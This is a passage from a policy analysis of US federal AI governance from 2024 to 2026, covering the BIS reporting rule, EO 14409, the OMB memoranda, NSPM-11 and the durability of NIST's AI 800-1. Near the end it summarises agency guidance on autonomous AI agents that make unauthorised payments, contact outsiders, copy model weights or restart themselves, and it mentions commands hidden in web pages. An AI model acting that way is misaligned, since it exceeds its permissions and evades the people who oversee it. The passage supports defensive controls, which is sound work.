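The legal basis was more open to criticism. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information to carry out the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS reasoned that military equipment and cybersecurity software would increasingly contain these models, so the government needed to know whether they were available, reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them.

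The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that Congress wrote the act for emergencies and that BIS was using it for purposes not directly linked to defence production. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought the rule was lawful. He pointed out that Congress had defined "national defense" widely enough to include critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties had used the act outside the defence industry, for example to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He accepted that presidents had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies, while BIS wanted reports indefinitely.

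Bullock had the better argument on the wording of the act, although a judge might have found a single survey easier to accept than permanent reporting. A lawsuit was unlikely in any case, because only the companies that had to report were well placed to bring one, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and for more time to answer. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

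### What became of the rule

BIS did not finish the rule before Trump took office. It had planned to add the reporting duty to the Commerce Department's regulations as section 702.7, but on 20 July 2026 Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the government's online edition, the eCFR's *Title 15* (2026). Companies have no quarterly reports to file, though BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

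A later president could revive developers' reports to the government fairly easily. BIS cited EO 14110 among its authorities, but it also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 Obama order that delegated powers under that act. Part 702 still requires companies to answer the Commerce Department's surveys, so the department could probably repeat its 2024 survey without a new rule, as long as the act remains in force. There is no public sign that it has done so under Trump.

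### The order of June 2026

Trump signed EO 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

Most of the order, which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. For example, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Section 3 is about the most capable models. In it, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August 2026 to do two things:

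- develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"
- design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early

The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The three agencies must also consult NIST's director when they design the framework, but Trump gave NIST no part in the final decision and did not mention its AI centre. It is unclear whether the agencies finished the framework on time.

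Developers can decline to take part, though Lennett puts "voluntary" in quotation marks. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits, and the order contains no penalty for refusing. The largest developers may feel some indirect pressure because they also want government contracts.

| Question | Reporting duty under EO 14110 | EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|
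| Is it compulsory? | Yes, with penalties under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Which models does it cover? | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Those with cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Who applies the test? | The developer, by counting operations | The NSA's director |
| What does the government get? | Plans, security measures and the developer's own test results | Access to the model |
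| When? | From the planning of the training run, then every quarter as proposed | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Which dangers? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks |
| Who leads? | BIS, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Can the government block a release? | No | No |
| What happened? | One survey; the quarterly rule remained a proposal | Framework due 1 August 2026 |

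Access to a model is in one respect better than a report, because government evaluators can run their own tests instead of trusting the developer's. But the access scheme is much narrower. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the centre at NIST might test it under its separate agreements with developers. Access also comes late, in the 30 days before release, so a company that keeps a model for its own use may never provide it. BIS would have asked about the same model before its training began.

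Keeping the cyber threshold secret makes sense, since developers could train a model to score just below a published one. But developers cannot use a classified threshold as a baseline for their own testing, and outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA has set it sensibly. The computing thresholds were cruder but public.

The Associated Press reported that Trump also announced a voluntary accord with six leading technology companies on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

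### The rules for agencies' own AI

Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls OMB's memoranda on agencies' AI "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures and requirements within agencies. Biden's OMB wrote two under EO 14110, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it.

EO 14179 gave OMB until 24 March 2025 to revise the two Biden memoranda on agencies' use and purchasing of AI. OMB issued M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing ten days late, on 3 April. They rescind and replace the Biden memoranda, according to the law firm alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025).

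According to Crowell's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024), the Biden OMB's memo M-24-10 covered threats to the public's rights and safety when agencies rely on AI in their decisions and actions. It did not cover criminals misusing a model, which is the subject of AI 800-1.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) applied its strictest rules to two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could endanger people, infrastructure or the environment, for example by controlling a dam. "Rights-impacting" AI affected such things as a person's civil rights or access to housing, credit or government services. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), issued under Trump, merged the two into "high-impact" AI. The merged category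 covers much the same subjects. ML Strategies, a consultancy, lists civil rights, privacy, education, housing, credit, employment, and health and safety among them.

The safeguards changed more than the categories did.

| Minimum safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Independent review | Separate requirement | Part of the impact assessment |
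| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Checking for and reducing discrimination | Separate requirement for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement; the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Consulting people outside the agency | Affected communities | End users and the public, where appropriate |
| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
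| Human review or appeal | Required where practicable | Required where appropriate |
| Letting people opt out | Required where practicable | Not required |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Under either memorandum, an agency that uses AI to recommend which disability claims to reject must test the system, assess its likely effects, train the staff who use it, and usually give claimants a way to appeal. M-24-10 also required the agency to check whether the system wrongly rejected some racial groups more often than others, and to tell rejected claimants that AI had played a part. Under M-25-21, the agency might find the same bias through its impact assessment, but it has more freedom to decide how thoroughly to look for it. Claimants who don't know that a system was involved are also less likely to challenge it.

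Agencies were required to have Biden's safeguards in place four months before Trump's OMB replaced them, unless they had an extension or a waiver. OMB then gave agencies another year to comply.

Lawyers and researchers have mostly emphasised the similarities, as in Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, governance boards and public lists of AI uses. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the 24 largest agencies had 180 days to publish an AI strategy, and all agencies must disclose any waivers they grant for high-impact systems. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers among the "key differences", but Biden's OMB had allowed them as well.

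The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is more guarded. It finds similar elements in the two memoranda on agencies' use of AI but describes Trump's version as more flexible and driven by the agencies. This description seems fairer, because OMB kept the procedures but removed several specific protections for individuals, so the strength of the rules now depends more on each agency.

Hunton's lawyers point to a strong preference for American-made AI in government purchasing. Government customers still ask developers for much of the same evidence on testing and risk as in 2024. But FAS found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase to assess the risks, because the AI guidance comes on top of the ordinary procurement rules.

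### The laws behind the memoranda

Trump could not have cancelled Biden's memoranda without replacing them, because Congress had ordered OMB in the AI in Government Act of 2020 to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. The memorandum had to address barriers to using AI, good practice in finding and reducing discriminatory bias, and the protection of civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Congress also required OMB to update it every two years for ten years, and agencies to publish plans for complying.

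Congress set a deadline of September 2021, but OMB did not issue M-24-10 until two and a half years later, after Biden had repeated the instruction in EO 14110. The duty survives a change of president because it is set by statute, but officials can still perform it late.

The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, added duties on contracts and on annual inventories of agencies' AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report some common uses collectively but requires them to list each high-impact use individually. It cites the act, M-25-21 and EO 13960, an order from Trump's first term. The inventories let the public see which systems an agency considers high-impact and ask about those it has left out.

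Congress left the details of the memorandum to OMB. For example, Congress required the memorandum to deal with bias but did not require agencies to notify people affected by AI decisions. OMB could therefore drop the notices in 2025 without asking Congress.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, was mainly about the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. It also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing and gave it specific tasks. NSM-25 remained in effect for more than 16 months after EO 14110 was revoked, until Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026.

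The deadlines in the table run from the date of NSM-25. None of the tasks appears in NSPM-11, so the last column shows what exists elsewhere.

| Task for the AI Safety Institute under NSM-25 | Due | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Act as developers' main government contact for testing | Continuing | The same role in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 task list |
| Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 | Voluntary testing agreements with five developers |
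| Issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks | 22 April 2025 | AI 800-1, still a draft |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks for abilities such as science, mathematics and coding | 22 April 2025 | AI 800-2, a draft on how to run benchmarks |
| Report its findings to the president every year | 21 July 2025 | None apparent |

Lutnick had given the renamed centre the most important of these roles, in very similar words, a year before Trump replaced NSM-25. The clearest loss is the annual report to the president, which Biden had wanted to cover the results of the institute's safety assessments and whether the tools behind them were good enough. The institute does not seem to have published one, though it could have submitted one privately.

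In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump names neither NIST nor its centre, and the commerce secretary is not among the officials he addresses. He gives similar-sounding work to others:

- The NSA and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October 2026.
- The NSA's AI Security Center, with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, was to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint red-team exercises.
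- By 3 September, OMB and the committee that oversees national security systems were to issue rules for AI in those systems, as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate.

Trump's tests under NSPM-11 are meant to show whether a system that soldiers or intelligence officers use will be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", whereas the institute's tests under Biden were meant to show whether a commercial model could help an outsider attack the United States. A model could therefore pass the new tests and fail the earlier ones. The new methods may be of limited use to other developers because the agencies may keep some of them classified.

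Trump also told agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. He named no company, but his administration was already in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had set limits on the Pentagon's use of its models.

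Commentary on NSPM-11 has focused on this change of emphasis. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speedy adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the references to constitutional rights as "lip service". NSPM-11 does prohibit unlawful surveillance and censorship, and holds commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties. But Trump left the detailed rules to later documents, including a classified annex, so their strength is hard to judge from outside.

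Trump also rescinded the guidance "associated" with NSM-25 without listing it. He most likely meant a framework that Biden's White House issued with the memorandum and that prohibited some military and intelligence uses of AI. He probably did not mean AI 800-1, although it cites NSM-25, because it is a draft for private developers from a department he did not address.

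## Why some documents lasted, and whether developers can rely on them

Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum and OMB rules with his own, but he seems never to have formally cancelled the Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats, the generative AI profile or AI 800-1. A developer that wants to use one of these three documents as a baseline needs to know whether any agency still supports it, and whether that could change.

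### Four outcomes

By late 2026, the main documents had met with four different outcomes:

- *Left standing without upkeep*: the agency finished the text and has not cancelled it, but nobody appears to be updating it. The generative AI profile and the Homeland Security report are examples.
- *Stalled*: the agency published a draft or proposal and then neither finished nor abandoned it. This happened to AI 800-1 and to the Commerce Department's rule on reports from AI developers.
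- *Replaced*: officials issued a new text on the same subject, as they did with the OMB memoranda, the national security memorandum and the framework for screening DNA orders.
- *Withdrawn*: officials cancelled the text and put nothing in its place.

There seems to be no clear example of a withdrawn document. The closest is the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, which was a committee rather than a document. The AI Risk Management Framework is hard to classify because NIST has not withdrawn it but says it is revising it.

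Officials have to publish something when they replace or withdraw a document, so outsiders can find a date and sometimes a reason. If a draft stalls or an agency neglects a finished document, outsiders can see only that nothing has happened for a while.

| Document | Basis | State in January 2025 | Author body since then | Adoption by outsiders | Fit with the new policy | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
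| AI Risk Management Framework | Statute | Final | NIST, intact | Wide, including banks and state laws | Partial | Left standing, under revision |
| Generative AI profile | Order, as a companion to a framework required by statute | Final | NIST, intact | Some, including Texas law | Partial | Left standing without upkeep |
| AI 800-1 | Order, a memorandum and a general statute | Draft | Renamed twice, with a narrower mission | Little public evidence | Mostly good | Stalled |
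| Homeland Security report on CBRN threats | Order | Final | Broken up by Congress | Little public evidence | Mostly good | Left standing without upkeep |
| DNA screening framework | Order | Final, with suppliers' duties still to start | White House science office, intact | Some suppliers | Good | Replaced in November 2026 |
| OMB memoranda on agencies' AI | Statute and order | Final and binding | OMB, intact | Agencies had to comply | Partial | Replaced in April 2025 |
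| National security memorandum (NSM-25) | President's own powers | Final and binding | White House, under new officials | Agencies had to comply | Partial | Replaced in June 2026 |
| Rule on developers' reports | Order and Defense Production Act | Proposal | Commerce Department bureau, intact | Not yet in force | Poor | Stalled |

### Which properties go with survival

Finishing the document before January 2025 seems to have mattered most. Both unfinished documents stalled, and no finished one disappeared without a successor. But the pattern is partly true by definition, since an agency cannot stall on a text it has already finished.

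Two documents released on the same day allow a better comparison. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), on 26 July 2024 NIST released final versions of three guidance documents, including the generative AI profile, and the first draft of AI 800-1. The profile and AI 800-1 came from the same agency under the same presidential order, but the profile is still a final NIST publication and AI 800-1 is still a draft. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Safety Institute wrote AI 800-1, while the profile belongs to a framework run by another part of NIST. The institute later changed its name, leaders and mission.

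A basis in statute gave documents limited protection. The OMB memoranda had one, but Trump's OMB replaced them 73 days after the revocation, the fastest replacement in the table. The reporting rule had weaker statutory support because the Defense Production Act allows the Commerce Department to collect information from companies but does not require it to. The department stopped collecting it.

Whether the issuing body still exists also explains little about whether a document survives. The Homeland Security report outlasted the office that wrote it, while the reporting rule never took effect even though the bureau behind it is intact. The issuing body matters much more for keeping a document up to date, because somebody has to notice when it is out of date.

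Documents that outsiders adopted were more likely to last, but it is hard to tell which caused which, because companies are more likely to adopt a document they expect to last. Texas legislators passed their AI act in 2025, after the revocation, so their reference to NIST's profile cannot explain why the profile had survived until then. The reference might discourage NIST from withdrawing the profile now.

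A good fit with the new policy did not protect a document either. The DNA framework suited Trump's aims better than any other document in the table, but his White House replaced it with a stricter one. The profile includes subjects that the White House wanted NIST to remove from its framework, yet NIST left the profile unchanged. Fit seems to be a better guide to whether the government keeps working on a subject than to whether it keeps a particular document.

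Legal force matches the outcomes more closely than any of the five properties in the table. The three documents that Trump's officials replaced were all binding. Two bound federal agencies, and the DNA framework was a condition on research grants. The three that they left in place are purely advisory. A president can ignore advice he dislikes, so he gains little by cancelling it, but his agencies have to follow a binding memorandum until he changes it. This explanation was devised after the outcomes were known, so it would need testing on other documents.

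Eight documents are too few to separate these causes. Even if each of the five properties had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and eight documents could cover at most a quarter of them. The documents are also not independent, since NIST wrote three of them and all eight went through the same change of president. The table omits many of the reports that Biden ordered. Most of those have probably been left in place without updates, because a finished report does not require anyone to make a decision.

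### How long executive orders last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) examined all the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The results supported a theory that an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed features and the political climate it later faces.

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and only about a quarter have been formally revoked. A non-ceremonial order has about an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president comes from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party held both the White House and Congress.

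One of these factors favoured EO 14110, since Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, but the other did not, since the next president was a Republican. The IAPP noted that Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order. When he did, he also revoked 77 other orders and memoranda. He had revoked eleven of Obama's orders on taking office in 2017.

Orders that directly move, release or set aside government property or staff are also about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term, because a new president often cannot undo the result. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and some other military equipment from local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the recall was complete, and in Michigan the National Guard had some of the vehicles blown up as targets.

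EO 14110 mostly told officials to write documents, and that kind of order is easier to revoke. The documents themselves are hard to withdraw once published. Trump could end the instruction to write AI 800-1, but not take back the copies that developers had already downloaded. Guidelines still need attention after publication, however.

An order can stay formally in force after people stop using it. In 1986 Reagan revoked at once more than 360 orders that his White House described as "obsolete or inactive". AI 800-1 may also be inactive, although NIST had not formally dropped it by March 2026.

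A second line of research is about who benefits from a policy. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to explain how an order can permanently shift policy by starting a "feedback loop" that softens opposition. Whether the order succeeds depends on the power of interest groups. The theory fits the AI Risk Management Framework fairly well, since banks and software companies invested in the framework and then lobbied to keep its structure. AI 800-1 does not seem to have gained such defenders. A few large developers would do most of the work of following it, and they have their own safety policies.

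Thrower later wrote on the blog Notice & Comment that scholars still needed to study how the drafting of an order inside the executive branch affects its durability. There appears to be even less research on how long agency guidance lasts after a president revokes the order behind it. The findings about orders are useful background, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a NIST guideline is to survive.

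### The Cybersecurity Framework as a test

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the closest older case. It began with an executive order, it is voluntary, and three later presidencies have kept it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014), Obama's White House acted because Congress had tried and failed to pass a law on the security of critical infrastructure. Obama signed EO 13636 on 12 February 2013 and gave NIST a year. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* describes how the agency used the time:

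1. It asked industry which security standards companies already used and how well they worked, and received more than 270 responses.
2. It held five workshops, where more than 3,000 people attended, and turned an annotated outline into a full draft between the second and the fourth.
3. It invited comments on a preliminary version for 45 days.
4. It published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

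NIST counts 15,000 comments over the whole process, so many people had helped write the Framework before anyone had to use it. For AI 800-1, NIST received feedback from more than 70 experts.

Congress added a statutory basis in December 2014 with *Public Law 113–274*, in which it told NIST to support a voluntary, industry-led set of cybersecurity standards "on an ongoing basis". Congress also copied a phrase from Obama's order, asking for a "prioritized, flexible, repeatable, performance-based, and cost-effective approach". The act gave no agency regulatory authority and authorised no additional money.

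Companies were already adopting the Framework by then. Dark Reading's *5 Years of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that more than 30% of US organisations were using it a year after its release. Insurers encouraged adoption by all but requiring it of customers who wanted cover against cyberattacks. *The First Trump Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2017), by the law firm Cooley, noted that commercial companies were using it well beyond the critical infrastructure it was meant for.

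The first change of president strengthened the Framework. *Executive Order 13800* (Trump, 2017) required every federal agency head to use it "or any successor document" and to report within 90 days on how the agency would do so. The order also relied on Obama's order to identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. The White House presented the change as holding the government to the standards it recommended to private industry.

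Under Biden, NIST (2024) released version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, the first major update since 2014, and widened the Framework's scope from critical infrastructure to all organisations. The work continued after Trump's return. NIST marked the release's second anniversary with *Celebrating Two Years of CSF 2.0!* (2026) and took comments until May on a draft guide to the Framework's accompanying reference material (NIST, 2026). *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the Framework to AI. The preliminary draft came out in December 2025 and has Lutnick's name on its title page as commerce secretary.

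The Framework is consistent with the idea that final, widely adopted documents survive. But it had nearly all of the properties that might explain survival when the presidency changed hands, so we can't tell which one was responsible. It also isn't evidence of what happens after a revocation, because Trump built on EO 13636 instead of revoking it. EO 13636 was also easier for a Republican to keep because it asked for voluntary standards to protect against hackers, whereas Biden's order combined voluntary guidance with compulsory reports and civil rights protections.

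Time is another possible explanation.

| Document | Published | Time until the next change of president |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 1.0 | February 2014 | 35 months |
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | 24 months |
| OMB's memorandum on agencies' use of AI | March 2024 | 10 months |
| DNA screening framework | April 2024 | 9 months |
| Homeland Security report on CBRN threats | June 2024 | 7 months |
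| Generative AI profile | July 2024 | 6 months |
| AI 800-1, second draft | January 2025 | 5 days |

The two documents that have been available longest are also the most widely adopted. If companies need a year or two to build a voluntary document into contracts, training and audits, most of the guidance that Biden ordered came too late to gain the support that protected the Cybersecurity Framework. An order signed in the third year of a presidency may therefore be a poor way to start a voluntary standard.

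### The case for relying on these documents

A published version stays citable. AI 800-1 has a number, a date and a label marking it as the second public draft, so a developer and its auditor can be sure they are reading the same text. Trump's order on "super intelligence" does not require agencies to alter older documents. Outsiders also still treated the draft as worth improving after the revocation. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended NIST for "structured and pragmatic guidance" in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (March 2025) and was pleased that some of the changes matched its earlier feedback.

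Much of the technical content does not depend on who is president. An uplift study still needs a comparison group, and a red team with less information than a real attacker will always give weak evidence that safeguards work. Replacing "AI" with "SI" does not change a margin of error. NIST has also kept some of the old approach under the new vocabulary. Its laboratory programme on "super intelligence" still takes what NIST calls a "risk-based approach", meant to maximise benefits and minimise negative consequences.

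This argument gives developers more reason to rely on NIST's advice about how to measure something than on its list of what to measure. How to test a model for racial bias is a technical question, but whether a federal guideline should cover bias is a political one, and the answer changed in 2025.

The government also resumed some of the work under other names. The best example is the October 2026 guidance from NIST's centre, the NSA and CISA on AI agents that act without instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance covers incidents such as unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders.

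The agencies advise developers to:

- give agents as little access as possible and run them on infrastructure used only once
- block network connections except to an approved list, through a gateway that staff monitor
- prevent agents from copying model weights or restarting themselves
- assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up
- assess the risk before each training run or evaluation, and start or resume only once the leadership is satisfied

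Biden's officials could have published most of this. The advice on assessing risk before starting is similar to the planning that AI 800-1 recommends, although the two cover different dangers. The agencies treat an action as "instructed" if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The October practices don't cover such cases, but a developer following AI 800-1 would consider them a possible form of misuse. A company could therefore use both documents with little overlap.

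Another part of NIST has started to address model theft, which AI 800-1 also aimed to prevent. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, NIST drafted SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres, in response to Trump's AI Action Plan. The draft covers access controls, supply chains, insiders, and attackers who send a model many queries and train a copy on its answers. Comments closed on 25 September 2026.

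The same analysis gives developers a more self-interested reason to follow NIST, whose voluntary security publications have become mandatory through procurement before. Federal contractors, for example, have to implement SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and some contracts require SP 800-161, which covers supply chains. A developer that already follows NIST's AI drafts would have less to change if the government wrote successors to those drafts into its contracts.

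### The case against

As a draft, AI 800-1 carries little authority. NIST can rewrite or drop it, and a regulator or court has little reason to treat unsettled text as the government's considered view. Developers may also replace any of its practices with an alternative, so customers learn very little from a company's claim to "follow AI 800-1" unless the company publishes its records, and nobody in the government checks whether it has.

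Finished texts, by contrast, have authority but go out of date. NIST called the AI Risk Management Framework a "living document" and promised to review it regularly, so the agency did not expect the 2023 text to stay accurate without updates. The generative AI profile still reflects the evidence and priorities of mid-2024. The Cybersecurity Framework went ten years before its first major update, which would be far too long for advice on testing AI models.

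Some parts of a document become outdated faster than others. Advice on randomising participants may last for decades, while a claim about what current models can do may be wrong within months. References to institutions can become outdated in a day, as happened to AI 800-1's suggestion that companies align their reports with the commitments they made to Biden's White House. Developers that rely on a whole document also rely on the parts that become outdated soonest.

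Officials can also change a document's purpose and vocabulary quickly. NIST (2026) listed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework as one of its tasks under the AI Action Plan, alongside technical work such as standards for data centres. The September 2026 order on "super intelligence" has so far changed only the wording, but lawyers writing on Mondaq advised federal contractors to ask, where necessary, whether requirements had stayed the same. They also thought the White House's forthcoming proposal for a legal definition could arguably include a provision overriding state AI laws.

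The centre's weak position is another reason for caution, because a baseline is more useful if its author can explain, correct and defend it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, credits the centre with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but describes it as sidelined. The centre had only a peripheral role in the administration's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No one in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

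Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The ban cannot have been complete, since the centre later posted its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Still, a developer that compared its own results with the centre's would have lost most of its reference points within a few weeks.

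### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to cite a fixed version. A developer could state in its safety policy that it plans tests for chemical and biological misuse according to appendix D of AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025. It could list its exceptions and keep its own copy in case NIST takes the file down. A new draft or another renaming would then not change what the developer had promised.

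The developer would have to maintain the text, however. It would need to correct the draft's mistaken example about uplift and replace tests that current models pass too easily. If an employee spent half a day on each of the 20 practices twice a year, the reviews would take 20 working days a year. This would be minor for a large AI company but might be noticeable for a small one. After several years of exceptions, continuing to use NIST's name might be misleading. A company also cannot stay with one version where state law refers to the latest one.

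A stronger basis in statute would give an agency a lasting duty, as it did for the Cybersecurity Framework. But passing and implementing statutes can be slow. Congress passed the 2014 act almost two years after Obama's order, and OMB issued its first memorandum under the AI in Government Act two and a half years late. Statutory authority can also expire, as it did for the Homeland Security office behind the CBRN report. The bills and proposals to make NIST's centre permanent would protect the centre more than its publications.

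Congress could write the technical advice into law, but it would have to pass an amendment each time a test became obsolete. A narrower law might work better. It could require NIST to keep old versions online, explain why it withdraws a document, and say within a fixed period whether it will finish a draft. This would cost very little and leave the content to experts. It would not stop a president from changing the content, though, and without extra staff, NIST might respond by publishing fewer drafts.

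Independent hosts such as the National Academies are better protected from changes in the White House. However, a study like theirs on biosecurity usually ends when its funding runs out, so it can become as outdated as an abandoned guideline. The Academies also cannot test unreleased models unless developers agree.

An international host would spread the risk across several governments. Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of what American developers might want from their own government. According to Transformer, it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American centre, and the Associated Press estimated an even larger funding gap. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre.

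But foreign institutes are also subject to political change. Britain's institute dropped "safety" from its name too, and its ministers can change its priorities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the United States and based its guide on a NIST draft, so it is not fully independent of Washington. The United States seems unlikely to support anything stronger. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

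Other countries and companies also have reasons to want NIST to keep its central role. Schlenoff, a NIST official, used a keynote for the American National Standards Institute to quote IBM's argument that American diplomacy should keep using the AI Risk Management Framework to bring allies' policies into line with those of the United States. The OECD also lists the framework in its register of policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations (*NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A national contact point added the entry in May 2026, ten months after the White House had asked for changes. The register can help people find the framework, but the OECD does not maintain the text.

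Industry standards do not depend on any president. The most obvious alternative for developers is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST has published a "crosswalk" that relates its framework to other documents, which should make switching easier. Insurers could strengthen such a standard by requiring it, much as they did with the Cybersecurity Framework.

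ISO charges for its standards and certification requires an outside auditor, while NIST's publications are free. Standards committees also tend to work slowly, and the companies that can send the most staff can influence the result. Left to themselves, developers may prefer requirements they already meet.

ISO/IEC 42001 also has a more basic limitation. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures, so a developer could satisfy it and still have no agreed method for finding out whether its model helps a novice make a weapon. NIST was trying to answer that question in AI 800-1.
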